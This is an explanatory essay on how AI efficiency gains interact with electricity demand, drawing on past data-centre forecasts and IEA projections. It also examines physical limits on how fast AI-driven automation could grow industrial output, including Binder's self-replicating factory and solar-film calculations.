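Suppose an improvement cuts both the energy and the price of a task by a factor of k. The effect on total energy use depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers react to a change in price. When the price falls by a factor of k, they buy k^e times as many tasks. Each task takes 1/k of the energy it took before, so:

**energy use afterwards ÷ energy use before = k^e × 1/k = k^(e − 1)**

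| Elasticity | Tasks after a tenfold improvement | Total energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | Half |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | Double |

A modest difference in elasticity determines whether the same efficiency gain halves energy use or doubles it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) writes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the elasticity for AI is hard to measure, partly because no comprehensive statistics exist on how much people use AI.

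The formula assumes that energy and price fall together. A better algorithm nearly fits this assumption because it saves chips and buildings as well as electricity. An improvement that saves only electricity has a much smaller rebound. Electricity made up about 16% of the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt site described earlier. If its operator needed a tenth as much electricity and paid the same for everything else, the cost of a task would fall by only 14%. Even with an elasticity of 1.3, people would buy about 22% more tasks, and energy use would fall by 88%.

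The formula also assumes that companies can supply everything people want to buy at the new price. A company with one gigawatt of power and a queue of customers can't do that. It will run its chips at full power before and after a tenfold efficiency gain, so it will complete ten times as many tasks with the same energy.

### The 1999 forecast

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with the letters and emails that followed. Huber and Mills accepted that chips were becoming much more efficient, but argued that demand for computing was growing faster. They estimated that the Internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that all computing used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect computing to use half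 the grid's electricity "within the next decade".

Much of the estimate depended on how much power a personal computer used. Huber and Mills put it at about 1,000 watts, including accessories such as a printer. Staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues from industry and government wrote to Forbes in reply that a computer and monitor used about 150 watts. A computer, monitor and printer in an office averaged only 60 watts over the year because people switched machines off or let them sleep. The staff and their colleagues added that the article had counted twice as many business computers as existed.

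Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at the same laboratory, and his colleagues then redid the whole calculation with measured data. Their memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), cut the estimate for the Internet about eightfold, which would make it 1% of US electricity. Mills defended his figures before Congress in February 2000. Koomey replied in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity needed to make it.

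Mills argued that official statistics counted most of the Internet's equipment in a large category called "other". Koomey replied that nearly two thirds of that category was an accounting correction unrelated to computers. He also pointed to total electricity sales, which had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and only 2.1% a year since, although Internet use had soared. If the Internet had added as much demand as Mills claimed, sales should have grown faster.

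The forecast was far too high. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity by 2010, according to a presentation by NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials. That figure excludes computers in homes and offices, but they could not plausibly have used the other 48% needed to match the forecast.

Huber and Mills's forecast failed largely because it started from the wrong figure. They expected computing's share of electricity use to rise from 13% to 50%, a 3.8-fold increase. The same growth from Koomey's figure of 3% would have brought the share to about 12%. They were right for a time that demand could grow faster than efficiency, since the electricity used by the world's data centres doubled between 2000 and 2005, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*.

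### The flat years from 2010 to 2018

For most of the next decade, efficiency kept up with demand. Eric Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues published the best-known study of this period in *Science* in 2020. Koomey (2020) summarises the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*.

| Worldwide, in data centres | 2018 compared with 2010 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) | 6.5 times |
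| Storage capacity | 26 times |
| Internet traffic | 11 times |
| Physical servers | 1.3 times |
| Electricity use | 1.06 times (from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours) |

The largest saving came from sharing servers. A company that runs each program on a separate server leaves most of its servers idle for much of the day, and an idle server still draws power. Operators learned to run many virtual machines on one server, so by 2018 they needed a fifth as many servers for the same work. Servers also became about four times as energy-efficient, and storage drives used just over a tenth as much energy per terabyte.

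Data centres also wasted less energy on cooling and in electrical equipment. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A perfect site would have a PUE of 1. The average PUE fell by 25% over the eight years.

Operators can't make most of these savings twice. Once a server is busy, it has no idle time left for other work. PUE can't go below 1, and the best large sites already achieve 1.1 to 1.2, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Moving from an older site with a PUE of 1.6 to one with 1.2 saves 25% of the energy, but going from 1.2 to 1 would save only another 17%. Chips can still improve, but Masanet's team calculated that all the known savings could offset just one more doubling of demand after 2018. If demand kept growing at the pace of the previous eight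 years, it would double in three years.

The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports the IEA's finding that data centres' electricity use grew 12% a year over the five years to 2024. Most of the growth came before AI consumed much of this electricity, so AI alone did not end the earlier flat period.

Masanet's figures are estimates from a model, and another respected group's estimate is much higher. *How much energy do data centers use?*, by a co-author of a review of 258 published estimates, reports that Masanet's group estimated 196 terawatt-hours for 2020 and Ralph Hintemann's estimated 400. The IEA puts the total at about 415 in 2024. If the total grew by 12% a year, it was about 260 in 2020, which is closer to Masanet's figure.

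People often cite this study to show that efficiency keeps energy use down. Without the efficiency gains, the computing done in 2018 would have needed about 1,260 terawatt-hours, though far fewer people would have bought it at the resulting price. But electricity use stayed flat over the decade despite a sixfold gain in efficiency. That was a success for people planning power plants, though it is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects efficiency to free up power that data centres already use.

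### DeepSeek and the demand for power

Before DeepSeek's breakthrough, analysts were arguing about whether computing's energy use would stay flat as AI grew, as it had during an earlier decade. In Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* (2024), the data analyst Alex de Vries said that AI could use more electricity than Argentina by 2027. Koomey compared the excitement about AI with the dot-com boom and doubted that AI would take over the whole economy. Others recalled a French think tank's claim that watching Netflix for half an hour caused as much carbon pollution as driving 6.4 kilometres, when the correct distance was between 9 and 91 metres.

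In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less to develop. John Quigley, a former environment secretary of Pennsylvania, concluded in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes into DeepSeek* that it had "demolished the justification" for a rush to build gas power plants. He wrote that DeepSeek might need as little as 2% of the chips and energy its competitors used. (EPRI's comparison with Meta's Llama model suggests about 10% for training.)

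Quigley accepted that cheaper AI would probably increase power use in the long run, but he expected the case for more gas plants to be weaker in the short and medium run.

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and in early 2026 the IEA reported that the leading cloud companies planned to spend $715 billion that year. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, since memory became about ten times as expensive between late 2024 and early 2026, so electricity use is a better measure of physical growth. According to the IEA, it rose 17% in 2025 across all data centres and 50% in those built mainly for AI.

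De Vries's forecast has been fairly accurate. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than three times their use in 2025, which implies that they used about 150 that year. Argentina uses roughly 140, so AI reached Argentina's level about two years earlier than he forecast.

One large fall in the cost of a model did not reduce companies' need for power. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's efficiency caused the growth, because companies had announced huge projects before R1 came out.

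### Energy per prompt

Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, a 33-fold drop over the year to May 2025. The IEA cites both figures in *Key questions on energy and AI*. The same prompt would have used about 7.9 watt-hours a year earlier.

A 33-fold fall in energy per task in one year is much faster than the underlying technology improves. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient in a year, as Ho and his colleagues found, and chips 1.4 times, energy per task should fall only about fourfold. The remaining factor of eight probably came from changes such as using a smaller model, answering more users at once and reusing stored results. Many of these changes give a one-time gain, as sharing servers did in the 2010s, so it would be a mistake to extend the 33-fold rate into the future.

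The median is also a poor guide to total energy use. It describes a typical text prompt and would hardly change if a few users started giving Gemini enormous jobs. The IEA compared tasks using open models and found that a short text answer from a medium-sized model used about 0.05 watt-hours. An agent that reasoned at length and called a model several times used about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much. These figures cover only the GPUs, and the IEA calls its figures for agents rough.

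A small shift towards agents could cancel a large gain in efficiency. Suppose every task becomes 33 times as energy-efficient, but some tasks switch from short answers to agents, which need a thousand times as much energy as a short answer. Average energy per task returns to its old level once about 3% of tasks have switched.

Ordinary chat uses little electricity. The IEA considered a case with 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all Internet searches, at a generous 1 watt-hour each. Those queries would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. But if everyone on Earth gave an agent one 50-watt-hour task a day, the total would be about 150 terawatt-hours a year, as much as all AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

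Agents may also change the elasticity of demand. A person can read only so many answers in a day, however cheap they are, which limits the rebound from cheaper chat. But one person can run many agents, and they can work through the night without anyone waiting for them, so demand for their work could keep growing long after people have all the chat they want.

The growth in 2025 roughly shows how demand responded overall. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If prices fell at the same rate and nothing else changed, a 50% rise in electricity use would imply an elasticity of about 1.18. But AI companies also reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, and better models could do work that older ones couldn't do at any price. Both would have raised demand even without lower prices, so the true elasticity could be below 1. In that case,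 AI used less energy than it would have without the efficiency gains, although total use still rose.

### Total demand and its forecasts

In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would double by 2030. This would bring it to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). That is equivalent to a constant 114 gigawatts. The projection is based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

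| Period | Electricity use in terawatt-hours | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 (Masanet's team) | 194 to 205 | 0.7% |
| 2018–2024 (Masanet's team, then the IEA) | 205 to 415 | 12% |
| 2024–2025 (IEA) | 415 to 485 | 17% |
| 2025–2030 (IEA projection) | 485 to 1,000 | 16% |

The projection for all data centres therefore continues the latest growth almost unchanged. It has also changed little during a period of booming investment. currentclimatedp, in *The IEA Weighs in*, records that the IEA's figure for 2030 was 945 terawatt-hours in its 2025 report and 950 in April 2026.

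For AI alone, however, the IEA assumes that growth in electricity use will slow sharply. Its April 2026 projection has AI-focused data centres going from about 150 terawatt-hours a year to 465 by 2030, which is growth of 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If they kept growing at 50%, they would use about 1,100 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than the IEA now expects for all data centres.

Limited supply causes the slowdown. The IEA's model starts from how many servers manufacturers expect to ship, and a shortage of fast memory limits AI servers to about 25 gigawatts a year through 2027. Grid connections are also slow. The IEA thinks these obstacles will ease after 2030 and that demand could then exceed its projection. The forecast is therefore more credible for 2027 than for 2030, because the factories that could meet the 2027 demand already exist or are under construction.

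The IEA also modelled a case in which AI becomes more efficient than in its main projection, through smaller models and other savings. It assumed that demand for AI would be the same in both cases, which means an elasticity of zero. If lower prices increase demand, the actual energy saving would be smaller, and with an elasticity above 1 there would be none.

### Lovins's case that the forecasts are too high

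Amory Lovins, who co-founded the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, was one of the first to dispute the 1999 forecast. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, warns that the same mistake is happening again. He blames the earlier forecast for helping to persuade investors to build hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. (He says it referred to 2020, but Huber and Mills gave it only a decade.)

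His main argument is that AI's efficiency roughly quadruples each year, while nobody knows how much AI people will want or pay for. Utilities could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on power plants for customers that never arrive. He also thinks people mistake booms in a few places, such as northern Virginia, for a national trend. US electricity use fell in 2023 and rose by only 2% in 2024, when data centres' share rose from 4.4% to 4.5%.

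Efficiency gains alone are a weak reason to expect low electricity demand. If AI's efficiency quadrupled in 2025 and electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 50%, those sites did about six times as much work as the year before. Lovins was right that energy per task would fall quickly, but the amount of computing grew faster than energy per task fell.

Lovins's claim that most queues of developers' applications to connect to the grid are a poor guide to future demand is better supported. The IEA agrees, because many of the projects will never be built. In Texas, according to the IEA, the queue of large users grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024, about three quarters of it data centres, to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts.

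Lovins and the IEA also agree that data centres will account for a small share of the growth in the world's electricity use to 2030. Lovins expected 5–10%, and the IEA puts it at slightly less than 10%. They disagree more about the United States, where Lovins thought a quarter of the growth was plausible and the IEA had projected 62%. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the IEA expects total US electricity use to rise by close to 2% a year to 2030. That is more than twice the rate of the past decade, but far less than some local forecasts suggest.

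Whether forecasts are inflated therefore depends on which ones Lovins means. He cites a McKinsey projection that demand from the world's data centres would rise by 441% between 2023 and 2030. He says they drew 41 gigawatts on average in 2023, so the projection implies about 220 gigawatts in 2030, nearly twice the IEA's figure. The evidence so far supports his scepticism about numbers like McKinsey's, but electricity use has been growing about as fast as the IEA projects.

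The comparison with 1999 is less convincing. Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computers were already using, and measurements with a power meter could have corrected them. Today's estimates have gaps too. Amazon does not publish its data centres' electricity use, for instance, so the IEA infers it from their water use. But an eightfold error is unlikely now that analysts can check their totals against server shipments and the electricity use that other large companies report.

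Forecasters could still be wrong about what customers will pay for. The IEA notes that simple text queries explain very little of the capacity AI companies are seeking. It adds that the companies that publish energy use per query have not said how they will divide this capacity between training, video, agents and other uses. If agents prove less useful than companies hope, demand could fall well short of forecasts even though today's measurements are correct.

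Lovins proposes that regulators make developers guarantee their payments for power with bonds or insurance. Other customers would then not have to pay for power plants built for data centres that failed or never opened. Forecasters also lack an estimate of future demand made by people who lose money if it is wrong, and the price of the insurance would give them one.

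## Physical limits on what AI could build and discover

Much of what people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines and cheaper goods, requires physical work. Even with unlimited power and chips, an AI would have to wait for cells to grow in a dish or for concrete to set. Some analysts conclude that abundant intelligence would change the physical world only gradually. Others calculate that once machines can do all the work of building more machines, industrial output could double every year or faster.

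### What intelligence cannot speed up

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei then asked what would hold them back. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and he expects science to face similar shortages once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five obstacles:

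- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test. A superintelligent physicist might do little better until someone builds a bigger accelerator.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
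- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need for consent slow down clinical trials, and they have held back technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

Only the last of these is set entirely by physical law. AI could loosen the others by designing faster laboratory methods, building instruments to collect the missing data, or helping people improve the rules for trials. Amodei therefore expects those limits to matter most at the start.

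For biology, he guesses that AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. His main evidence is that good ideas have often come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that they lacked insight rather than experiments. But the example is a success chosen in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many equally clever ideas failed in the laboratory.

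Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast on average. The difference comes from having to wait for experiments to finish. AI could run thousands of them at once, but if each round takes a year and builds on the last, only one round fits in the first year.

### The bottleneck formula

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It applies to any process whose steps follow one another:

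**speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (share left unchanged + share sped up ÷ speed-up of that share)**

Suppose AI makes 90% of a research project 100 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 10%. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100, or 0.109, of the original time, so it is about 9 times as fast. If AI did the 90% instantly, the project would still be only 10 times as fast. Halving the time for the slow 10% instead would make the project about 17 times as fast.

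The formula gives Amodei's guess of a tenfold speed-up in biology if intelligence can remove all but a tenth of the time research takes. For a hundredfold speed-up, the share that intelligence can't remove would have to be below 1%. Nobody has measured this share for biology, and it can change as scientists invent new methods, so the formula is more useful for showing what a forecast assumes than for making one.

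### Weak links in the economy

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". For example, a factory with unlimited engines but no extra tyres can't make more cars. In their model, automation speeds up economic growth only gradually, because people still do some essential tasks and improve at them slowly.

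How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. In a standard model where every task starts out equally important and a share of them becomes unlimited:

**growth in output = (1 ÷ share of tasks not automated)^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))**

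The table gives the results when AI supplies 95% of tasks without limit and people produce as much as before in the other 5%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 160,000 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the result matches Amdahl's law. A modest change in the elasticity turns a useful improvement into an explosive one, and economists can estimate it only from past changes far smaller than full automation.

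Damon Binder, a physicist by training and researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), answers that the displaced workers would move to the remaining tasks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers a case where people must still do one task in 20. If everyone moves to that task, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, even if nothing can substitute for the task. He expects people to have automated that task by then. His answer works for tasks most people can learn, but much less well for tasks that require a scarce skill or involve a delay that extra workers can't shorten.

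### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest steps to come after invention. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. It separates the invention of a method from its use in products and from the gradual spread of those products. In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates these stages with a language model, a code editor built on it, and the people who begin making simple apps with that editor. Each stage has its own speed limit, and slow adoption can also hold back invention, because developers learn what to improve from seeing a product in use.

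According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the AI system.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that AI is already spreading faster than this account implies, because individual workers start using it without waiting for their institutions. Binder notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. He thinks AI able to do all human work would spread like an influx of skilled workers, who fit into existing jobs. He adds that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years of slow adoption would make little difference.

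But fast adoption doesn't guarantee fast results. In a note on AI research, Narayanan points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster, but he sees no clear evidence that users are better off. Amdahl's law would predict a moderate speedup. If writing code took a third of delivery time, doing it instantly would make delivery only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI, and he considers that bottleneck useful for keeping AI under control.

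The two sides disagree more about whether this human role will disappear than about physics. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. Binder's calculations start after such a discontinuity, when machines can already do every job in industry.

### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes growth speeding up in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces. Forethought estimates that better workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again, a roughly tenfold increase overall.

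Robots then replace the human workers. Once robot-run factories can make every part of new robots and factories, growth no longer depends on the number of people. In the last stage, extremely small machines (nanotechnology) do the building. Forethought expects small machines to reproduce faster than large ones, as small organisms do.

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought thinks self-replicating robots could start by doubling in about a year, based on two calculations. The first is that US manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half of their physical capital, so that capital could produce its own equivalent in roughly two years, or sooner if factories ran day and night under better management. The second is that a $100,000 robot that did six times the work of a labourer paid $40,000 a year would earn back its price in five months. Having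 to build new factories raises this second estimate to between one and two years, and free AI labour for design and management brings it back to about one.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles, based on the history of other industries. The table starts with a doubling time of one year and ends when the number of robots doubles every six or seven weeks, about as fast as a rat population can in good conditions.

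| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time taken | Growth in the number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 8 times |
| 3 | 5.3 years | 500 times |
| 5 | 8.8 years | 33,000 times |

Forethought's upper bound on speed also comes from biology. Fruit flies are complex enough to have brains, yet they can double their numbers in days. But a fly lives on food that other organisms have already made, while an industrial economy has to mine ore, smelt it and generate its own electricity. The flies show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they are weak evidence of how fast an industrial economy could do so.

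### How fast today's factories could copy themselves

Binder replaced such analogies with government statistics. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, for example how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses. Other tables give the machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. For a single industry that makes its own machines, the calculation would be:

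**growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital) ÷ capital**

If $100 of capital produces $100 of output a year, $50 is left for expansion after subtracting $40 for inputs and $10 for wear. Reinvested continuously, that surplus lets capital grow at a rate of 50% a year and double in about 17 months.

In the first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder did this for 398 US industries at once. He used the mathematician John von Neumann's method to look for the mix of industries that can grow fastest when the economy reinvests everything it makes. He assumed that production methods stayed as they were in 2017, except that robots and AI replaced all the workers.

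Each row of the table adds a cost to the row before. The middle column assumes factories run around the clock, as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance, and the last column assumes they never stop.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, wartime operation | Doubling time, no stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
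| Costlier mining and a shift from fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consuming nearly half of output | 26 months | 15 months |

Labour costs little in this calculation because a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour recovers its price in six weeks. Computing costs even less. People work only about 2,000 hours a year, so if matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, one server with eight GPUs can replace more than a hundred workers.

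These prices matter more than Binder suggests in his later article, where he writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not greatly affect growth. In his table, that increase lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Growth would still be very fast, but robots that broke often or needed far more computing would slow it noticeably.

Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital for the same output over the first few doublings, but this would barely slow growth in the model because mining is such a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, since a fourfold expansion would use up most of what remains. Running everything on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time to about 18 months. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage wouldn't last the night,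 and Binder agreed, so the actual doubling time would be longer.

Today's economy could not grow this fast at first, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. At maximum growth, machinery would be 17% of output instead of 1%. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in two. Meanwhile, investors would compete for scarce machine tools, and the prices of physical goods would rise.

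Other choices could speed up growth without any new invention. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers have replaced workers with expensive machines. An economy with nearly free robot labour could return to older methods that need less capital, do without offices, and build equipment to last a few years instead of thirty. He estimates that such changes would bring the doubling time to four to eight months.

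Delays become more important as growth gets faster. Binder uses a simple formula to show why:

**growth rate = growth rate without delays × e^(−growth rate × delay)**

An economy that would grow 100% a year if new capital came into use immediately would grow 70% a year if that capital took six months to come into use. If its machines became ten times as productive, it would grow 1,000% a year without the delay but only about 265% with it, because greater productivity can't remove the wait, as with Amodei's experiments.

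### Energy payback time

Binder next asked how fast growth could be with better technology. He started with energy, because every other industry needs it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if all its output went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most a tenth each day:

**maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time**

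The shortest possible doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time, or about a week for this panel.

Using the same US tables, Binder puts the payback time of present solar power at 1.6 years, including the energy used by all its suppliers. Solar power could therefore double no faster than every 13 months, while steelmaking could replace its own inputs in under three weeks. Energy is by far the tightest constraint in an economy that runs on solar panels.

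Making the materials more efficiently would help only a little. Physical law sets a minimum, which chemists can calculate, on the energy needed to separate a metal from its ore. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio. These plants could cut their energy use by at most about half, while chips could become hundreds of times more efficient.

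Binder therefore tried to use less material. Most of a solar panel's mass is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year covers the cost of its replacement long before it fails. His design is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, generate the electricity. Perovskite is a type of crystal that absorbs light very well.

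The film takes about 4.1 megajoules per square metre to make. In a sunny place it delivers an average of 40 watts:

**200 watts of sunlight × 25% efficiency × 0.8 for dust, heat and wiring = 40 watts**

At 40 watts, the solar cell generates the 4.1 million joules used to make it in about 28 hours. But a factory also needs electricity at night and may be far from the cells. Binder therefore added cables, converters, aluminium power lines 1,000 kilometres long, and batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. The whole system takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to build it. Most of that energy goes into the equipment that carries the electricity, so better solar cells alone would not shorten the time much.

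The energy needed to build the factories adds to the total. An aluminium smelting cell uses as much energy in 16 days as it took to build. Over twenty years of operation, the construction energy is negligible, but it matters in an economy that doubles every two weeks, because most smelters are only a few weeks old.

| What Binder counts | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to build the solar system | 7 days |
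| The same, with delays in processing and installation | 9 days |
| Energy to build the system and its factories | 13 days |
| The same, with delays | 16 days |

Transport delays would lengthen the doubling time further, but even with an extra twelve days at every link in the supply chain, it would stay between about ten days and a month for the designs he considered.

So an apparent limit of 13 months may fall to a few weeks through a change of design, with the energy cost of materials left as it is. This is strong support for the view that forecasts treat present technology as fixed. But the result depends on several things that don't yet exist:

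- Robots must do all the work at almost no cost in energy, with little waiting between steps.
- Perovskite cells must survive a year outdoors and work at 25% efficiency at large scale. The best laboratory cells of this kind have reached 28%.
- The catalyst in the batteries must last a year, while researchers have shown only that it lasts hundreds of hours.
- Factories must be lighter than today's. Most of Binder's are one to six times as quick to pay back their energy as the present industry, but his delivery vehicles are 19 times as quick.

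Material shortages would also soon force design changes. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the perovskite contains, would run out at about 100 terawatts (trillion watts). That is roughly five times the world's present energy use, so the system would reach that level in less than three doublings. Iodine can be extracted from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks a version without caesium should be possible.

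### Chips, robots and the likelihood of an explosion

The calculation that gives a doubling time of weeks covers only the energy system. Binder acknowledges that robots, vehicles and chips need much longer supply chains and could be the slower part. His calculation for the whole economy includes them, but only roughly, because he treats robot-making as a blend of existing industries, such as machinery and electronics, and the tables combine many kinds of chip factory.

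One reader argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because a very complex industry with long lead times may not grow much faster even with far more money. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could make up for the long lead times by starting more factories early. He added that he had not studied the question in detail.

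His own figures partly support him. If every building in the economy took four years to complete, the average part of a building would wait about two years before use, but the economy would still double in about 17 months. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, so construction time alone would not prevent rapid growth. But the model assumes that twice the capital produces twice the chips, so it can't represent a shortage of know-how at the one company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. A robot economy would have to reproduce that know-how as well as the buildings.

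Even a sound calculation that something is possible wouldn't show that it will happen. In a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo writes that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Binder's main reason for thinking this likely is competition. If one state bans the robots, its neighbour can build the factories and take the profits. If two countries start out equal, after two years one that reinvests everything would have about twice the output of one that reinvests half. This makes a lasting worldwide ban hard to imagine. The argument is less convincing about speed, since governments can agree on safety rules without banning anything, and local residents have already stopped data centres that would have been very profitable.

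Binder says that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. His calculations are therefore most useful to someone who already expects AI to do all physical work. Such a person can't assume that shortages of steel, copper or energy would keep growth near today's rate.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and people use about 2 × 10^13 watts. Energy use would have to grow about 60-fold, or about six doublings, for waste heat to equal 1% of the absorbed sunlight. That would take six years if energy use doubled every year, or about three months if it doubled every 16 days.

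The planet would have to warm by about 0.6°C to radiate 1% more heat, and by more once the warmer air held more water vapour. That would not end industry, but the next doubling of energy use would raise the extra heat to 2%, and three more would raise it to 16%. This limit applies in full to nuclear power, including fusion.

Solar power partly avoids the waste heat problem, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. A panel on dark ground adds little heat, but on bright sand that reflects 35% of the light, a panel that reflects 10% absorbs an extra 50 watts per square metre, slightly more than the 40 watts of electricity it delivers. Land area also limits solar power. Binder calculates that covering all the world's land with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 300 times present energy use, or a little over eight doublings.

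These limits allow enormous growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use grew in proportion, a tenfold increase in output would produce about a sixth of the heat in the 1% case.

Physical limits are harder to reconcile with the fastest scenarios. Forethought suggests that the number of robots could be doubling in less than a day before the Earth ran out of room for them. If robots start by doubling once a year, and their growth rate doubles after every three doublings, their number would have to grow about 50-million-fold before they doubled daily. The world has around five million industrial robots. Fifty million times as many, using one kilowatt each, would need twice as much power as all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Forethought's claim could still hold if the robots were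 far smaller, or if they became cheaper to make after fewer doublings, so that growth sped up sooner.

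## How to weigh a physical constraint against a possible technology

AI forecasters have to compare constraints that engineers can measure today, such as the wait for an electrical transformer, with technologies that nobody has built, such as Binder's plastic solar film. Forecasters of computing and energy have faced the same problem for decades. Some overlooked real limits, and others expected growth to stop at obstacles that soon disappeared.

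### Clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second, measured in gigahertz (billions per second). It doubled about every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*. The chip industry planned for further increases in its roadmap, in which more than 800 contributors set out what chips would have to achieve over the next 15 years. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives the 2001 edition's figures. The industry cut them sharply in 2007, according to a forum discussion called *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* The last column of the table projects clock speed from the new starting point of 4.7 gigahertz at the new growth rate of 8% a year.

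| Year | 2001 roadmap | 2007 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 gigahertz | 4.7 gigahertz |
| 2010 | 11.5 gigahertz | 5.9 gigahertz |
| 2013 | 19.3 gigahertz | 7.5 gigahertz |
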